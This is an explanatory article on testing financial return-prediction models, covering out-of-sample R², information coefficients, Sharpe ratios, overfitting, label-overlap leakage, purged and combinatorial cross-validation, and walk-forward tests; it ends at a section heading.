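# Hold-out, walk-forward and out-of-sample validation of models that predict financial returns

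## Predicting returns and testing on unseen data

A return-prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that forecasts how much a financial asset, such as a company's shares or a stock index, will gain or lose over a coming period. Hedge funds, banks and academic economists build these models from past prices and other records. They also have to judge the models mostly on past records, which is a problem because anyone who searches old prices for long enough will find a rule that would have made money, whether or not it predicts future returns.

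A model is overfitted when researchers fit or choose it based on chance patterns in one sample, so that it does worse on new data. To guard against this, they usually keep some data away from the model. They call the data they use to build or choose a model in-sample, and data that play no part in either out-of-sample. A good in-sample score may come from overfitting or from a signal, which is a pattern that helps predict future returns and persists beyond the sample in which it first appeared. A good out-of-sample score is supposed to mean that the model has found a signal.

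### From forecast to position

A model's inputs should ideally be things its builder could have known on the date of the forecast. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, tried to predict American stock market returns from dividends and earnings relative to prices, interest rates, inflation and a few other series, some of which go back to the early 1870s. Researchers have proposed many more predictors for individual companies. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, put the number of proposed company characteristics in the hundreds. The model's output is a forecast of the label, the value it is trained to predict, such as the return over the next 20 trading days. The label is often an excess return, meaning the return above that of a safe asset such as a Treasury bill.

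A forecast earns nothing until someone turns it into a position. With a single risky asset, a textbook investor who likes return and dislikes variance puts this share of wealth into it:

$$w_t = \frac{\hat r_t}{\gamma \sigma^2}$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the forecast excess return, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the part of the return that the forecast misses, and $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. Suppose the forecast for next month is 0.5%, the standard deviation is 4.5% and $\gamma$ is 3. The investor then holds about 82% of wealth in stocks. If the forecast rises to 0.8%, the share goes to about 132%, which requires borrowing. (Campbell and Thompson capped it at 150% and ruled out negative positions.)

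Researchers working with many assets commonly rank them by predicted return. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for stock predictors, evaluates forecasts using a portfolio that holds equal amounts of the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns. Other strategies use a rule for when to buy and sell, without a numerical forecast. Researchers can test any of these strategies with a backtest, which simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data.

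### Three measures of performance

Out-of-sample R² compares the model's errors with those of a very simple rival, the average of all past returns:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual return, $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast from data up to the previous period, and $\bar r_t$ is the average return up to the previous period. A positive value means that the model had smaller squared errors than a forecast that always used the past average. Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch had found that the historical average almost always forecast the market better than the standard predictors did, and Campbell and Thompson wrote their paper in reply. A worthless predictor has a slightly negative expected out-of-sample R², because estimating its coefficient adds error.

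The information coefficient (IC) suits models that compare many assets on the same date. It is the correlation across assets $i$ between predictions and realised returns, usually computed on ranks so that a few extreme stocks do not dominate:

$$IC_t = \mathrm{Corr}_i\left(\mathrm{rank}(\hat y_{i,t}),\ \mathrm{rank}(y_{i,t})\right)$$

Researchers then average $IC_t$ over all test dates. An average of 1 would mean a perfect ranking on every date, and random guessing gives about 0.

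The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, applies to the profits of a strategy and not to its forecasts. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of that excess return, and scales the result to a year:

$$SR = \frac{\bar e}{s_e}\sqrt{q}$$

Here $\bar e$ and $s_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the excess return per period, and $q$ is the number of periods in a year. Over $q$ independent periods, the mean grows by a factor of $q$ and the standard deviation by $\sqrt q$, so their ratio grows by $\sqrt q$. For scale, Campbell and Thompson's monthly data since 1871 give a Sharpe ratio of 0.374 for holding American stocks.

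The three measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If forecasts depart from the average return in the right direction but by twice as much as they should, the IC is unaffected, because rescaling the forecasts does not change their correlation with returns. The R² is zero, because the overshooting adds as much error as the correct direction removes. The Sharpe ratio also depends on choices such as how the investor sizes positions and whether the backtest subtracts trading costs (*AlphaDiverse* reports returns before costs).

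### How weak a useful signal is

Suppose a model of monthly stock-market returns reaches an R² of 0.5%. For well-scaled forecasts R² is the square of the correlation between forecast and return, so the correlation is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the chance that the model correctly guesses whether the return will be above or below its average is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.07)}{\pi} \approx 52\%.$$

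Over ten years of monthly forecasts, the model should get about 63 out of 120 right. Guessing by coin flip would get 60 right on average, but that number typically varies by five or six in either direction.

*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) notes that out-of-sample R² for stock returns generally stays below 1%, while its own models of electricity prices average more than 30%. Campbell and Thompson report a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43% for one of their better predictors, a smoothed earnings-to-price ratio, after setting to zero any coefficient with the wrong sign and any negative forecast.

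Such a number sounds useless, and Campbell and Thompson's most helpful contribution is probably their explanation of why it isn't. In their model, an investor who ignores the predictor earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the market over one forecast period. An investor who uses the predictor earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}.$$

When both quantities are small, the proportional gain is close to $R^2/S^2$, so R² should be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, not with 100%. The market's annual Sharpe ratio of 0.374 corresponds to a monthly ratio of 0.108, whose square is about 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% therefore raises the average portfolio return by 36%, or about 1.7 percentage points a year for an investor with $\gamma = 3$. Part of this gain compensates for extra risk, and the calculation excludes trading costs.

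The same formula gives a reason to distrust large R² values. A monthly R² of 10% would multiply the investor's average excess return more than tenfold. If returns were that predictable, somebody would already be very rich, so Campbell and Thompson conclude that investors should suspect highly successful regressions of being spurious. A larger R² should be more believable at longer horizons, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows with the horizon.

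Forecasting many assets at once is the other way to make a weak signal pay. *Quant 4.0* (2023) gives the standard formula, which Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn called the fundamental law of active management:

$$IR = IC \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}$$

The information ratio, $IR$, is like the Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark instead of the risk-free rate. Breadth is the number of independent bets in a year. An IC of 0.07 gives an information ratio of about 0.24 with 12 bets a year and 1.4 with 400. Five hundred bank shares that rise and fall together count as far fewer than 500 independent bets, and a manager who adds bets by acting on weaker forecasts will usually lower the IC.

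### Why market data are hard to test on

Testing a signal this faint takes a great deal of data, and finance has surprisingly little. Kelly and Xiu point out that standard datasets linking the economy to markets hold only a few hundred monthly observations, and that more observations arrive only as time passes. Researchers can't collect more on demand, as developers of image-recognition software can by taking more photographs. Nor can they rerun the 1990s to see how a strategy would have done if events had gone differently, so every backtest on actual prices draws on the same history. Adding predictors doesn't help, because it doesn't add any returns to test them against.

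The observations are also less independent than they look. Palomar, in *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, a section of a textbook on portfolio optimisation, notes that daily returns can be nearly uncorrelated and still far from independent, because the size of today's move helps predict the size of tomorrow's. Overlapping labels add more dependence. If each label is a 20-day return, the labels for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days, and 1,000 daily labels contain only about 50 that don't overlap with one another.

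Conditions also change over time. Campbell and Thompson split their record into three periods and found that valuation ratios forecast returns best in 1927–1956, slightly less well in 1956–1980 and worst in 1980–2005. They link the dividend-price ratio's poor performance in the last period to companies' growing use of share repurchases to return cash, which changed what the ratio measured.

Competition changes the data more systematically. A trader who can predict that a price will rise buys now, which pushes the price up immediately and leaves less of the rise to predict. As others learn of the pattern, prices correct faster. The asset manager AQR, where Kelly also works, contrasts this with image recognition in *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, noting that cats do not turn into dogs once an algorithm gets good at spotting cats. A model that was right about past returns can fail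 on future ones partly because people used it.

### Overfitting in a small example

One popular trading rule has two settings, $m$ and $n$, with $m$ smaller than $n$. Each day, a trader following the rule compares a share's average price over the last $m$ days with its average over the last $n$ days, owning the share when the shorter average is higher and staying out otherwise. If both settings can run from 1 to 200 days, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and a computer can backtest all of them in moments.

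If the computer is instead given a price that moves by coin flips, no pair has any predictive value, but one of the 19,900 will still make the most profit. It will be a pair that happened to buy just before a run of heads and sell just before a run of tails. Because those runs are specific to this series, the winning pair has an expected profit of zero on the next thousand flips, like all the others.

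Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, ran an experiment of this kind with a slightly richer rule. They generated 1,000 daily prices as a random walk and searched 8,800 combinations of entry day in the month, holding period, stop-loss level and direction. The best combination bought on the eleventh business day of each month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, more than three times that of American stocks since 1871. A significance test that ignored the other combinations gave a less than 1% chance that the true Sharpe ratio was below zero. A researcher who saw only this result could easily attribute it to mid-month pay cheques.

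Overfitting is usually less complete than in these pure cases. Even a model with a real signal has to estimate its coefficients from noisy data, so it fits some of the noise. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) measures this effect with a replication ratio, the share of the expected in-sample Sharpe ratio that remains out of sample. In the simplest setting, with one asset and one predictor, the ratio depends only on the amount of training data and the true strength of the signal. It is zero for a useless predictor and approaches 100% as the signal strengthens. Signals in finance are weak, so some shrinkage is normal even for a model that wasn't chosen from many candidates. Bailey and colleagues themselves suspect that most impressive backtests mix a valid insight with some overfitting.

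### Four ways to test

In a hold-out test, the analyst sets aside a block of data before modelling and uses it only to test the finished model. In Palomar's illustration, the analyst uses 70% of the data for design and 30% for the test, and splits the design data again to choose the model's settings without touching the test block. The result shows whether one fixed model predicted returns in one particular period.

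A walk-forward test fits the model on past data, tests it on the next period, moves forward and repeats, then joins the results from the test periods into one record. It is meant to show how regular refitting would have performed at the time. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits the method to Robert Pardo's books on trading systems.

Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others, so that every observation is used once for testing. Analysts use it to estimate how well a type of model predicts returns it was not trained on, averaged over all the conditions in the sample. Some of the training data come later than the test data, and market data require corrections at the boundaries between training and test data, known as purging and embargo.

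A live record is what a deployed model has earned, and its most recent months or years are the model's live trailing performance. This recent performance shows whether the model makes money now, at real prices and after real costs. In *The Dangers of Backtesting*, Palomar cites an argument by Robert Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz that a live record is the only true out-of-sample test, because researchers have lived through any historical hold-out period and know when markets rose and fell. David Leinweber and his colleague Sisk used a compromise between a historical hold-out and a live record. They presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the following six months of data, a practice they called model sequestration.

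Joining the test periods of a walk-forward study into one record can hide large differences between them. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) examines a rule that bets that the prices of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares will come back together after they drift apart. The rule has one threshold for opening a trade and another for closing it. The study chose the best thresholds on two years of data, tested them on the next year, and did this three times. The best opening threshold moved from 1.30 standard deviations to 2.15 and then to 2.00. The Sharpe ratios in the three test years were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. The joined record had a respectable Sharpe ratio of 0.64, but all the profit came from the first year, which had twelve trades. The other two years had one trade each, and fourteen trades are too few to call the rule either good or bad.

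### How a good score can mislead

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model before the test. For example, the label for a five-day return forecast made on 30 December runs into January, so a training set that includes every forecast made that year also contains a few January returns. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026), a study of neural networks that forecast returns, avoids this by assigning each observation to the period in which its five-day window ends. Look-ahead bias is the form of leakage in which a simulated decision uses information that did not yet exist on its date. Economic statistics are a common source, because agencies revise them. Campbell and Thompson tested one predictor that relied on consumption data whose definitions the American statistical agency changed in 2003. They used the revised series and warned that investors may not have had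 it in real time.

The choice of predictors can also leak later knowledge into a test. A researcher today who tests a model on the 1990s will naturally include the characteristics that later papers found to matter, but an investor at the time could not have known to use them. *Real Time ML* (2024) replaced such a list with more than 18,000 signals that an investor could have built mechanically from company accounts. Machine learning still produced worthwhile out-of-sample returns, but they were considerably weaker than those in earlier studies.

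A worthless strategy can test well by luck, even if the analyst makes no mistakes. Under standard assumptions, its measured Sharpe ratio over $y$ years scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Roughly one worthless strategy in six will therefore show a Sharpe ratio above 1 after one year, and about one in 44 will after four years. Picking the best of many trials makes the in-sample winner look better still, but fresh data can expose it. In simulations of worthless strategies, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) found that the winner's score fell back to chance level on a separate walk-forward set. An analyst who adjusts the model after each look at the test score gradually turns the test data into training data, which makes the test less able to expose a lucky winner.

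A score can also accurately reflect a real pattern that later fades because traders compete it away or the economy changes. In that case the test was sound, and the mistake was to infer that the pattern would last. An outsider would find this hard to tell from luck. Bailey and colleagues argue that many seasonal trading rules never had a real effect, though the owner of a disappointing strategy would usually prefer to hear that the market caught on. Someone who finds a leak should fix the data and rerun the test, but if the pattern has faded, there may be nothing left to fix.

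Tests on unseen data can also reject models that do predict returns. This error gets less attention, but with signals this weak it must be common. Campbell and Thompson, in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their article, showed that a variable that truly predicts returns, with a stable coefficient, is still quite likely to do badly out of sample for a long time. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) makes a related point. Models with very many inputs cannot recover all of a true pattern from limited data, so their out-of-sample scores systematically understate how predictable returns are. A poor score may mean that there is no signal, or that the model had too little data to learn it.

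## Why shuffled cross-validation misleads on market data

Financial datasets are small, and cross-validation lets analysts use every observation for both training and testing. The usual version shuffles the observations before dividing them into five or ten equal parts, so each model trains on 80% or 90% of the data. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) describes it as the standard method for most machine-learning applications.

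Shuffled cross-validation assumes that observations are independent, like blood samples from different patients. *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (López de Prado, 2017) compares financial data to the samples left after a laboratory accident in which someone spills blood from each tube into the next nine. Labels that span several days mix neighbouring observations in much the same way, and shuffling puts some of the mixed observations in the training data and the rest in the test data.

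### How overlapping labels leak

Let $r_t$ be the return on day $t$, and let the label for day $t$ be the sum of the next $H$ daily returns (logarithmic returns add up in this way):

$$Y_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_{t+H}$$

Suppose that daily returns are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, so that each label has variance $H\sigma^2$. Two labels that start $d$ days apart share $H-d$ daily returns if $d$ is less than $H$. Only the shared returns contribute to the covariance, which is therefore $(H-d)\sigma^2$. Dividing by the variance gives

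$$\mathrm{Corr}(Y_t, Y_{t+d}) = \frac{(H-d)\sigma^2}{H\sigma^2} = 1 - \frac{d}{H}.$$

Twenty-day labels have a correlation of 0.95 when they start one day apart and 0.75 when they start five days apart. Labels that start twenty or more days apart are uncorrelated. In shuffled five-fold cross-validation, each neighbour of a test day has an 80% chance of being in the training data, so about 96% of test days have at least one immediate neighbour there. Of the 38 days whose labels overlap with a given test label, about 30 are training days.

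This overlap is harmless unless the model can match a test day to the training days close to it. Most models are given features and not dates, so they can do this only through the features. If the features were fresh random numbers every day, the training day that best matched a test day would be arbitrary, and its label wouldn't help. Market features usually change much more slowly. A share's return over the past 250 days has 249 days in common with tomorrow's value of the same feature, so by the formula above the two correlate at 0.996. According to López de Prado, when neighbouring days have nearly the same features and nearly the same labels, a model trained on one day will tend to predict the next correctly even if the feature is irrelevant.

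The leak also affects models that rank many shares against one another. A share that beat its peers over the 20 days from Monday almost certainly beat them over the 20 days from Tuesday as well.

### A high score on pure noise

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 days of random, independent returns with 20-day labels, and the model's only feature is the company's age in days. The model is a nearest-neighbour rule that finds the training day with the closest age and predicts that day's label. Nothing in these data predicts returns, so a valid test should give an average correlation of about zero between predictions and labels.

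Under shuffled five-fold cross-validation, the nearest training day is one day away for 96% of test days and two days away for nearly all the rest. The expected correlation is about 0.95.

Now cut the same 1,000 days into five consecutive blocks of 200 and hold out one whole block at a time. Most test days are now more than 20 days from any training day, so the labels that the model copies are unrelated to the right answers. The expected correlation falls to about 0.08. All of that comes from test days near the edges of a block, where labels still overlap with training labels, and it goes to zero once the analyst deletes the overlapping training days. (Zero is an average over many random series. With only 50 non-overlapping labels, one series could easily give a score 0.1 or more away from it.)

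Company age is an extreme case because it identifies the date exactly. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, reports that, on pure noise, shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an IC of 0.32 and consecutive blocks gave 0.004. Linear regression is also affected, even though it can't look up individual days. With five slow, unrelated features and about 50 effectively independent labels, it will fit roughly a tenth of the variance of pure noise, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. Shuffling carries most of that fit into the test score because the test days are scattered among the training days.

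Real signals are far smaller than this. A correlation of 0.07 is respectable for monthly market returns, so even a small leak can imitate a real signal. Suppose that, in a long sample, the features lead the model to an overlapping training day for only one test day in ten, and to an unrelated day otherwise. Overlapping labels correlate at 0.5 on average, so the model would score about 0.05 on noise, which many analysts would trade on. This mistake still occurs in practice: *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) found that 26 of 28 AI-agent runs that validated on randomly chosen days overstated their IC by more than 0.2.

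A score that collapses when the analyst splits the data in time order is a warning sign of leakage, according to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026). A collapse doesn't prove a leak, because the score would also fall if a real pattern had faded. But a drop from 0.3 to nothing on the same features is hard to explain without a leak.

### Purging and embargo

López de Prado's remedy keeps cross-validation but removes the training observations that overlap with the test. It works as follows:

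1. For each observation, record the first and last day whose returns enter its label.
2. Cut the sample into consecutive blocks, without shuffling, and choose one as the test block.
3. Purge: delete every training observation whose label shares at least one day's return with a test label. This covers training labels that start inside a test label, end inside one or span the whole of one.
4. Embargo: delete a few more training observations immediately after the test block.
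5. Fit the model on what remains, score it on the test block, and repeat with each other block.

Suppose there are 1,000 days, five blocks and 20-day labels, and the test block is days 401 to 600. The first test label starts with the return on day 402, and the last one ends with the return on day 620. The label for day 382 ends with day 402, so it overlaps and has to go, while the label for day 381 ends one day earlier and can stay. After the test block, the label for day 619 starts with day 620 and also has to go. The purge therefore removes days 382–400 and 601–619, which is 19 days on each side, and leaves 762 of the 800 training days. The first and last blocks have a neighbour on only one side, so 781 days remain when the analyst tests on either of them. (López de Prado's written rule also counts two labels as overlapping if they share only a single price, which removes one more day on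 each side.)

The embargo removes more training days just after the test block, because their features draw on prices from inside it and returns may be serially correlated. López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of the sample, which is ten days here. This brings the number of days deleted after the test block to 29 and leaves 752 training days. By this reasoning, no embargo is needed before the test block, because a training label that was complete before the test began contains only information that a trader would have had.

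The 1% figure is a rule of thumb, and ten days seems short for a feature that uses the previous 250 days. Li proves a bound on the harm from training on later data, which is a better guide. The bound depends on how strong the dependence in the process remains across the gap between a test point and the next training point, not on how much later data the analyst uses. If daily returns really are independent, labels more than 20 days apart are independent too, and purging removes the label leak completely. If some dependence lasts for three months, the gap needs to be about that long.

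Purging can't fix a shuffled split. With 200 test days scattered at random, purging keeps a training day only if none of the 38 days around it is a test day. The chance of that is about 0.8 to the power of 38, so on average fewer than one of the 800 training days would be left. Purging also removes more training days when labels are long. With 250-day labels and the same middle block, it leaves 302 training days.

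Walk-forward tests need purging too, though only before the test block. On the last day of training, the most recent 20-day labels aren't complete yet, so a trader could not have trained on them. The futures data that Bencsik and colleagues gave their agents are a careful example. A feature dated day $t$ uses only data available by day $t$, each label is complete 21 trading days after its date, and 41 days separate the last training day from the first test day.

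### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

A walk-forward test runs through history in one order and produces a single record. López de Prado criticizes the method because an analyst can easily overfit a single record and because the early decisions are based on very little training data. His alternative, combinatorial purged cross-validation, holds out several blocks of data at a time and repeats the test for every combination of blocks.

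The analyst cuts the sample into $N$ consecutive groups and holds out $k$ of them, purging and embargoing around each. The number of possible splits is

$$\binom{N}{k}.$$

Any given group is in the test set whenever the other $k-1$ held-out groups come from the remaining $N-1$. Each group therefore gets tested

$$\binom{N-1}{k-1} = \frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

times, by models trained on different data. Taking one set of forecasts for each group and joining them in date order gives a complete simulated record, called a path, and there are enough forecasts for $\binom{N-1}{k-1}$ paths.

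With $N=6$ groups and $k=2$ held out at a time, there are 15 splits and 5 paths. Split 1 holds out groups 1 and 2, split 2 holds out groups 1 and 3, and so on up to split 5, which holds out groups 1 and 6. One path takes the forecasts for groups 1 and 2 from split 1, group 3 from split 2, group 4 from split 3, group 5 from split 4 and group 6 from split 5. The other four paths use the remaining forecasts.

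The appeal of this method is that it gives a distribution of Sharpe ratios instead of one number. The spread between paths shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of training data, but it gives very little information about what would have happened in a different history. All the paths cover the same dates and returns, and differ only in what the models trained on. A rule with nothing to fit, such as always holding the index, would produce five identical paths, so its Sharpe ratios would have no spread, even though six years of data would leave the true ratio uncertain by about 0.4.

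More paths can also mean less training data. In *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation*, Nicolini, Gopalan and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks that choose portfolio weights. They divided each dataset into 10 groups and held out 8 at a time, which gave 45 splits and 36 paths, with a purge and an embargo of 21 days each. The models trained on only about 3.5 years of data on average, though most of the datasets covered almost 20 years. Holding out 2 groups at a time would also have given 45 splits, with only 9 paths but about four times as much training data.

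### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Shuffled cross-validation can be valid even when observations depend on each other. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that it works for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, provided that the model's errors are uncorrelated. They also found that it compared well with tests on later data, both in simulations and on real data. The result assumes that the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and that the model includes all the relevant past values.

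Shuffled cross-validation works under these conditions even though tomorrow's row of data contains today's target, because the row contains it as an input. In each row, the model has to predict that day's new shock, and if shocks are uncorrelated, those in neighbouring rows don't help predict it. A model that predicts tomorrow's return from the last five daily returns comes close to meeting the conditions.

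Overlapping return labels violate the condition that forecast errors be uncorrelated. If daily returns are unpredictable, the best possible forecast of a 20-day return is a constant. The forecast error is then the label minus that constant, so neighbouring errors have the same 0.95 correlation as neighbouring labels. Adding more past values to the model, the usual cure for correlated errors, does not help here. Yesterday's label would greatly improve a prediction of today's, but it will not be known for another 19 days. The most recent complete label started 20 days ago and has no returns in common with today's. Keeping only every twentieth label would restore uncorrelated errors but reduce 1,000 rows to 50.

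Most return models don't meet the other conditions either. They use predictors such as valuation ratios and company accounts, which are not past values of the return, and Campbell and Thompson's results by period suggest that the relationship between valuations and returns has not been stable.

Software can check the condition on errors. In R, *CVar {forecast}*, by Caceres and Hyndman, combines ordinary cross-validation for autoregressive models with a Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation among a model's errors over time. Caceres and Hyndman warn that if the errors are correlated, the cross-validated score can be too optimistic and analysts shouldn't use it.

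Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the result even for models that pass this check, because leaving out a row does not remove its shock from the training data. In an autoregression, the shock on day $t$ changes that day's value, which is the input for day $t+1$ and affects every later value. The fitted coefficients therefore depend slightly on the shock in the held-out value. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average only if a model's forecast is uncorrelated with that shock, and in general the two are correlated. The resulting bias can differ between models and so change which one ranks first.

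Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure it, and the bias disappears as the sample grows. For an analyst with 20-day labels, it is probably minor compared with label overlap. It could still matter when two candidate models perform almost equally well, which is common with signals this weak.

Statisticians left gaps between training and test data long before the term "purging" was used. In 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which tests on one observation at a time and removes $h$ observations on either side of it. Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, replaced the single test observation with a block of $2v+1$ and called the method hv-block. With 1,000 days, $v=100$ and $h=19$, each model is tested on 201 days and trained on 761, or on as many as 780 when the test block is near either end of the sample.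 The test block moves forward one day at a time, giving 800 overlapping tests. The hv-block method is nearly the same as purged cross-validation, except that any extra gap applies on both sides of the test block. Racine wanted the training and test data to be close to independent, whereas the embargo only has to block information that a trader could not have had.

Racine also stated that hv-block is consistent, meaning that the chance of choosing the best model approaches 100% as the sample grows. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, found a gap in the proof. Racine's proof relies on an earlier one that requires every pair of observations to appear together in the same number of test sets. Consecutive blocks can't satisfy this, since the first and last days of the sample never share a test block. Whether hv-block is consistent is therefore an open question, although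 Racine's simulations were encouraging. Even if the theorem were true, it would suit finance poorly, because it requires the test block to become far larger than the training set as the sample grows.

Holding out blocks can also make a model look worse than it is. Roberts et al. (2017), writing about ecological data, warn that this may remove a whole range of conditions from the training data, forcing the model to extrapolate. A return model tested on the only financial crisis in its sample has the same problem. For a trader this may not be a flaw, because the next crisis probably won't look like the training data either.

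### Training on data from after the test block

Every method above except the walk-forward test trains some models on data from after their test period. Analysts disagree about whether this is acceptable after purging the overlap. *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* calls such backtests very dangerous in practice and advises against them, while López de Prado prefers them to walk-forward tests.

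The case for using later data is sample size. Li proves a simple limit on any method of splitting a sample:

$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the sample in the smallest training set, $\beta$ is the share that gets tested, and $\Lambda$ is the largest share that any model trains on from after one of its test points. Five-fold cross-validation has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 1$ and $\Lambda = 0.8$, so it reaches the limit. A walk-forward test uses no later data, so $\Lambda$ is zero, and a test that covers 60% of the sample must fit its first model on 40% or less.

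With weak signals, the extra training data is worth a lot. Schnaubelt derives an approximation for a model that predicts a series from its previous value. Leaving out a term for changes within the training period, it is

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_{test}^2 - (\varphi_{test} - \varphi_{train})^2 - \frac{1-\varphi_{train}^2}{n},$$

where $\varphi$ is the true coefficient in each period and $n$ is the number of training observations. If the coefficient is a steady 0.07, a model trained on 400 observations can expect an R² of about 0.24%, and one trained on 800 can expect about 0.37%. But if the extra observations come from a time when the coefficient was different, the middle term grows. A gap of 0.035 between the training and test coefficients costs about 0.12 percentage points, which cancels the benefit of doubling the data.

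Drift also changes what cross-validation measures. Suppose the coefficient falls steadily over five blocks, from 0.100 to 0.040, and each block is long enough for estimation error to be negligible. The R² in each test is then:

| Test block | True coefficient | Cross-validation | Walk-forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.86% | no earlier data |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.69% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.49% | 0.44% |
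| 4 | 0.055 | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Average | | 0.46% | 0.34% |

If the decline continues, the coefficient in the next block will be 0.025. A model trained on all five blocks will use 0.070 and get an R² of −0.14%. Both averages are much too optimistic. Cross-validation's is the more optimistic of the two because it tests the middle blocks with models trained on data from before and after them, while a trader has only earlier data. Both methods give the same result for block 5, because all the other blocks come before it. That result is also the closest to what the trader will get, which an analyst who looks only at the average would miss.

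Later data can also reflect how people responded to the test period. A model trained on 2009–2017 and tested on 2008 will have learned from a long recovery, and from investors and regulators who remembered the crash. Purging doesn't remove this effect, because none of the training labels overlap with the test period. Li likewise concludes that an embargo cannot fix the problem when the process generating the data changes over time.

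López de Prado replies that walk-forward results depend on the order in which events happened to occur. A share strategy that learned from the falls of 2007–2009 and then from the long rally to 2017 would behave very differently if the same years came in reverse. He argues that if training on the future were such an advantage, backtests run backwards in time should systematically beat those run forwards. He says they don't, but gives no figures. He also seems to miss part of the objection, which is that a trader has to live through events in one order, whether or not the reverse order is easier to predict.

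*Backtesting with Historical Market Data* offers a compromise that never trains on future data. It runs many walk-forward tests, each on a random subset of the assets over a random period within the sample. Its example draws 200 such tests from ten shares over 2017–2020, each using eight shares and two years of data. Comparing the tests shows how much the results depend on particular shares and dates, but together they still provide only four years of evidence.

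The choice between purged cross-validation and a walk-forward test probably depends on the purpose of the test. Purged cross-validation makes better use of scarce data for comparing settings of a model whose relationships are fairly stable. A walk-forward test more closely matches the task of estimating what a strategy will earn next, which is consistent with Schnaubelt's finding that shuffled cross-validation gave the least accurate error estimates on American shares.

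### Leaks that no split repairs

Purging deletes rows from the training data. It can't help if later information has already entered the features themselves or decided which rows are in the dataset, and nor can a hold-out set or a walk-forward test. (The same goes for anything a language model has read about the test period.)

Scaling is an easy way to leak future information into a model. Suppose an analyst divides each share's price by its highest price in the whole sample. The feature equals 1 only at the share's peak in the sample, so a model trained on many shares will learn that prices fall after a 1. Subtracting a full-sample average is less blatant, but the result still indicates whether today's value is high compared with later ones.

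Choosing features on the whole sample is worse than scaling on it, because the choice uses the labels. Suppose an analyst has 50 non-overlapping 20-day returns and 1,000 worthless features. The features' correlations with the returns will have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the strongest will reach about 0.45. If the analyst picks that feature and only then divides the data into blocks, the correlation will usually appear in both the training and test blocks, because the feature was chosen for its correlation across all of them. *Model validation in machine learning* notes that creating the folds afterwards does not undo this. The problem is also well known outside finance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a 2002 study by Ambroise and McLachlan in which it severely biased error estimates for gene-expression data. Analysts can avoid it by repeating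 every step that learns from data, including scaling and selection, inside each training set.

Revised data, like the consumption series that Campbell and Thompson warned about, are harder to fix because the analyst may not know about the revisions. Company accounts cause a similar problem, since a report for the year to December usually comes out weeks or months later. In both cases the later information is in the test row's features, so deleting training rows doesn't remove it. The analyst needs a point-in-time database, which stores each figure as it stood on each date.

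Researchers can also use hindsight to choose which days to test on. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which studies models that predict the direction of the next day's price move, runs some of its tests only on days when that move turned out to exceed a threshold. The paper notes that this is an offline benchmark and not a rule for making decisions, since a trader can't know in advance whether the move will exceed the threshold.

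The list of shares can leak information about the future in the same way. One of Nicolini and colleagues' datasets contains 66 Nasdaq securities, chosen because they had no missing prices from January 2003 to December 2022. Every company on such a list survived for 20 years, which nobody could have known in 2003. A rule that buys shares after a steep fall will look better than it should on these data, because they exclude the companies that fell and never recovered. The bias matters less for comparing methods, which is the study's main purpose, since every method uses the same 66 securities, but it makes the returns unreliable. Schnaubelt avoids most of this problem by drawing the shares for each test period from the companies that were in the S&P 500 on its first day.

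## How much a hold-out or walk-forward test can prove

A hold-out test can give the wrong answer even if the analyst avoids every leak and uses the held-out data only once, on a single finished model, because a few years of returns contain a lot of luck. The error rates depend mainly on the length of the test and the strength of the signal, so an analyst can estimate them before running the test.

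### The sampling error of a Sharpe ratio

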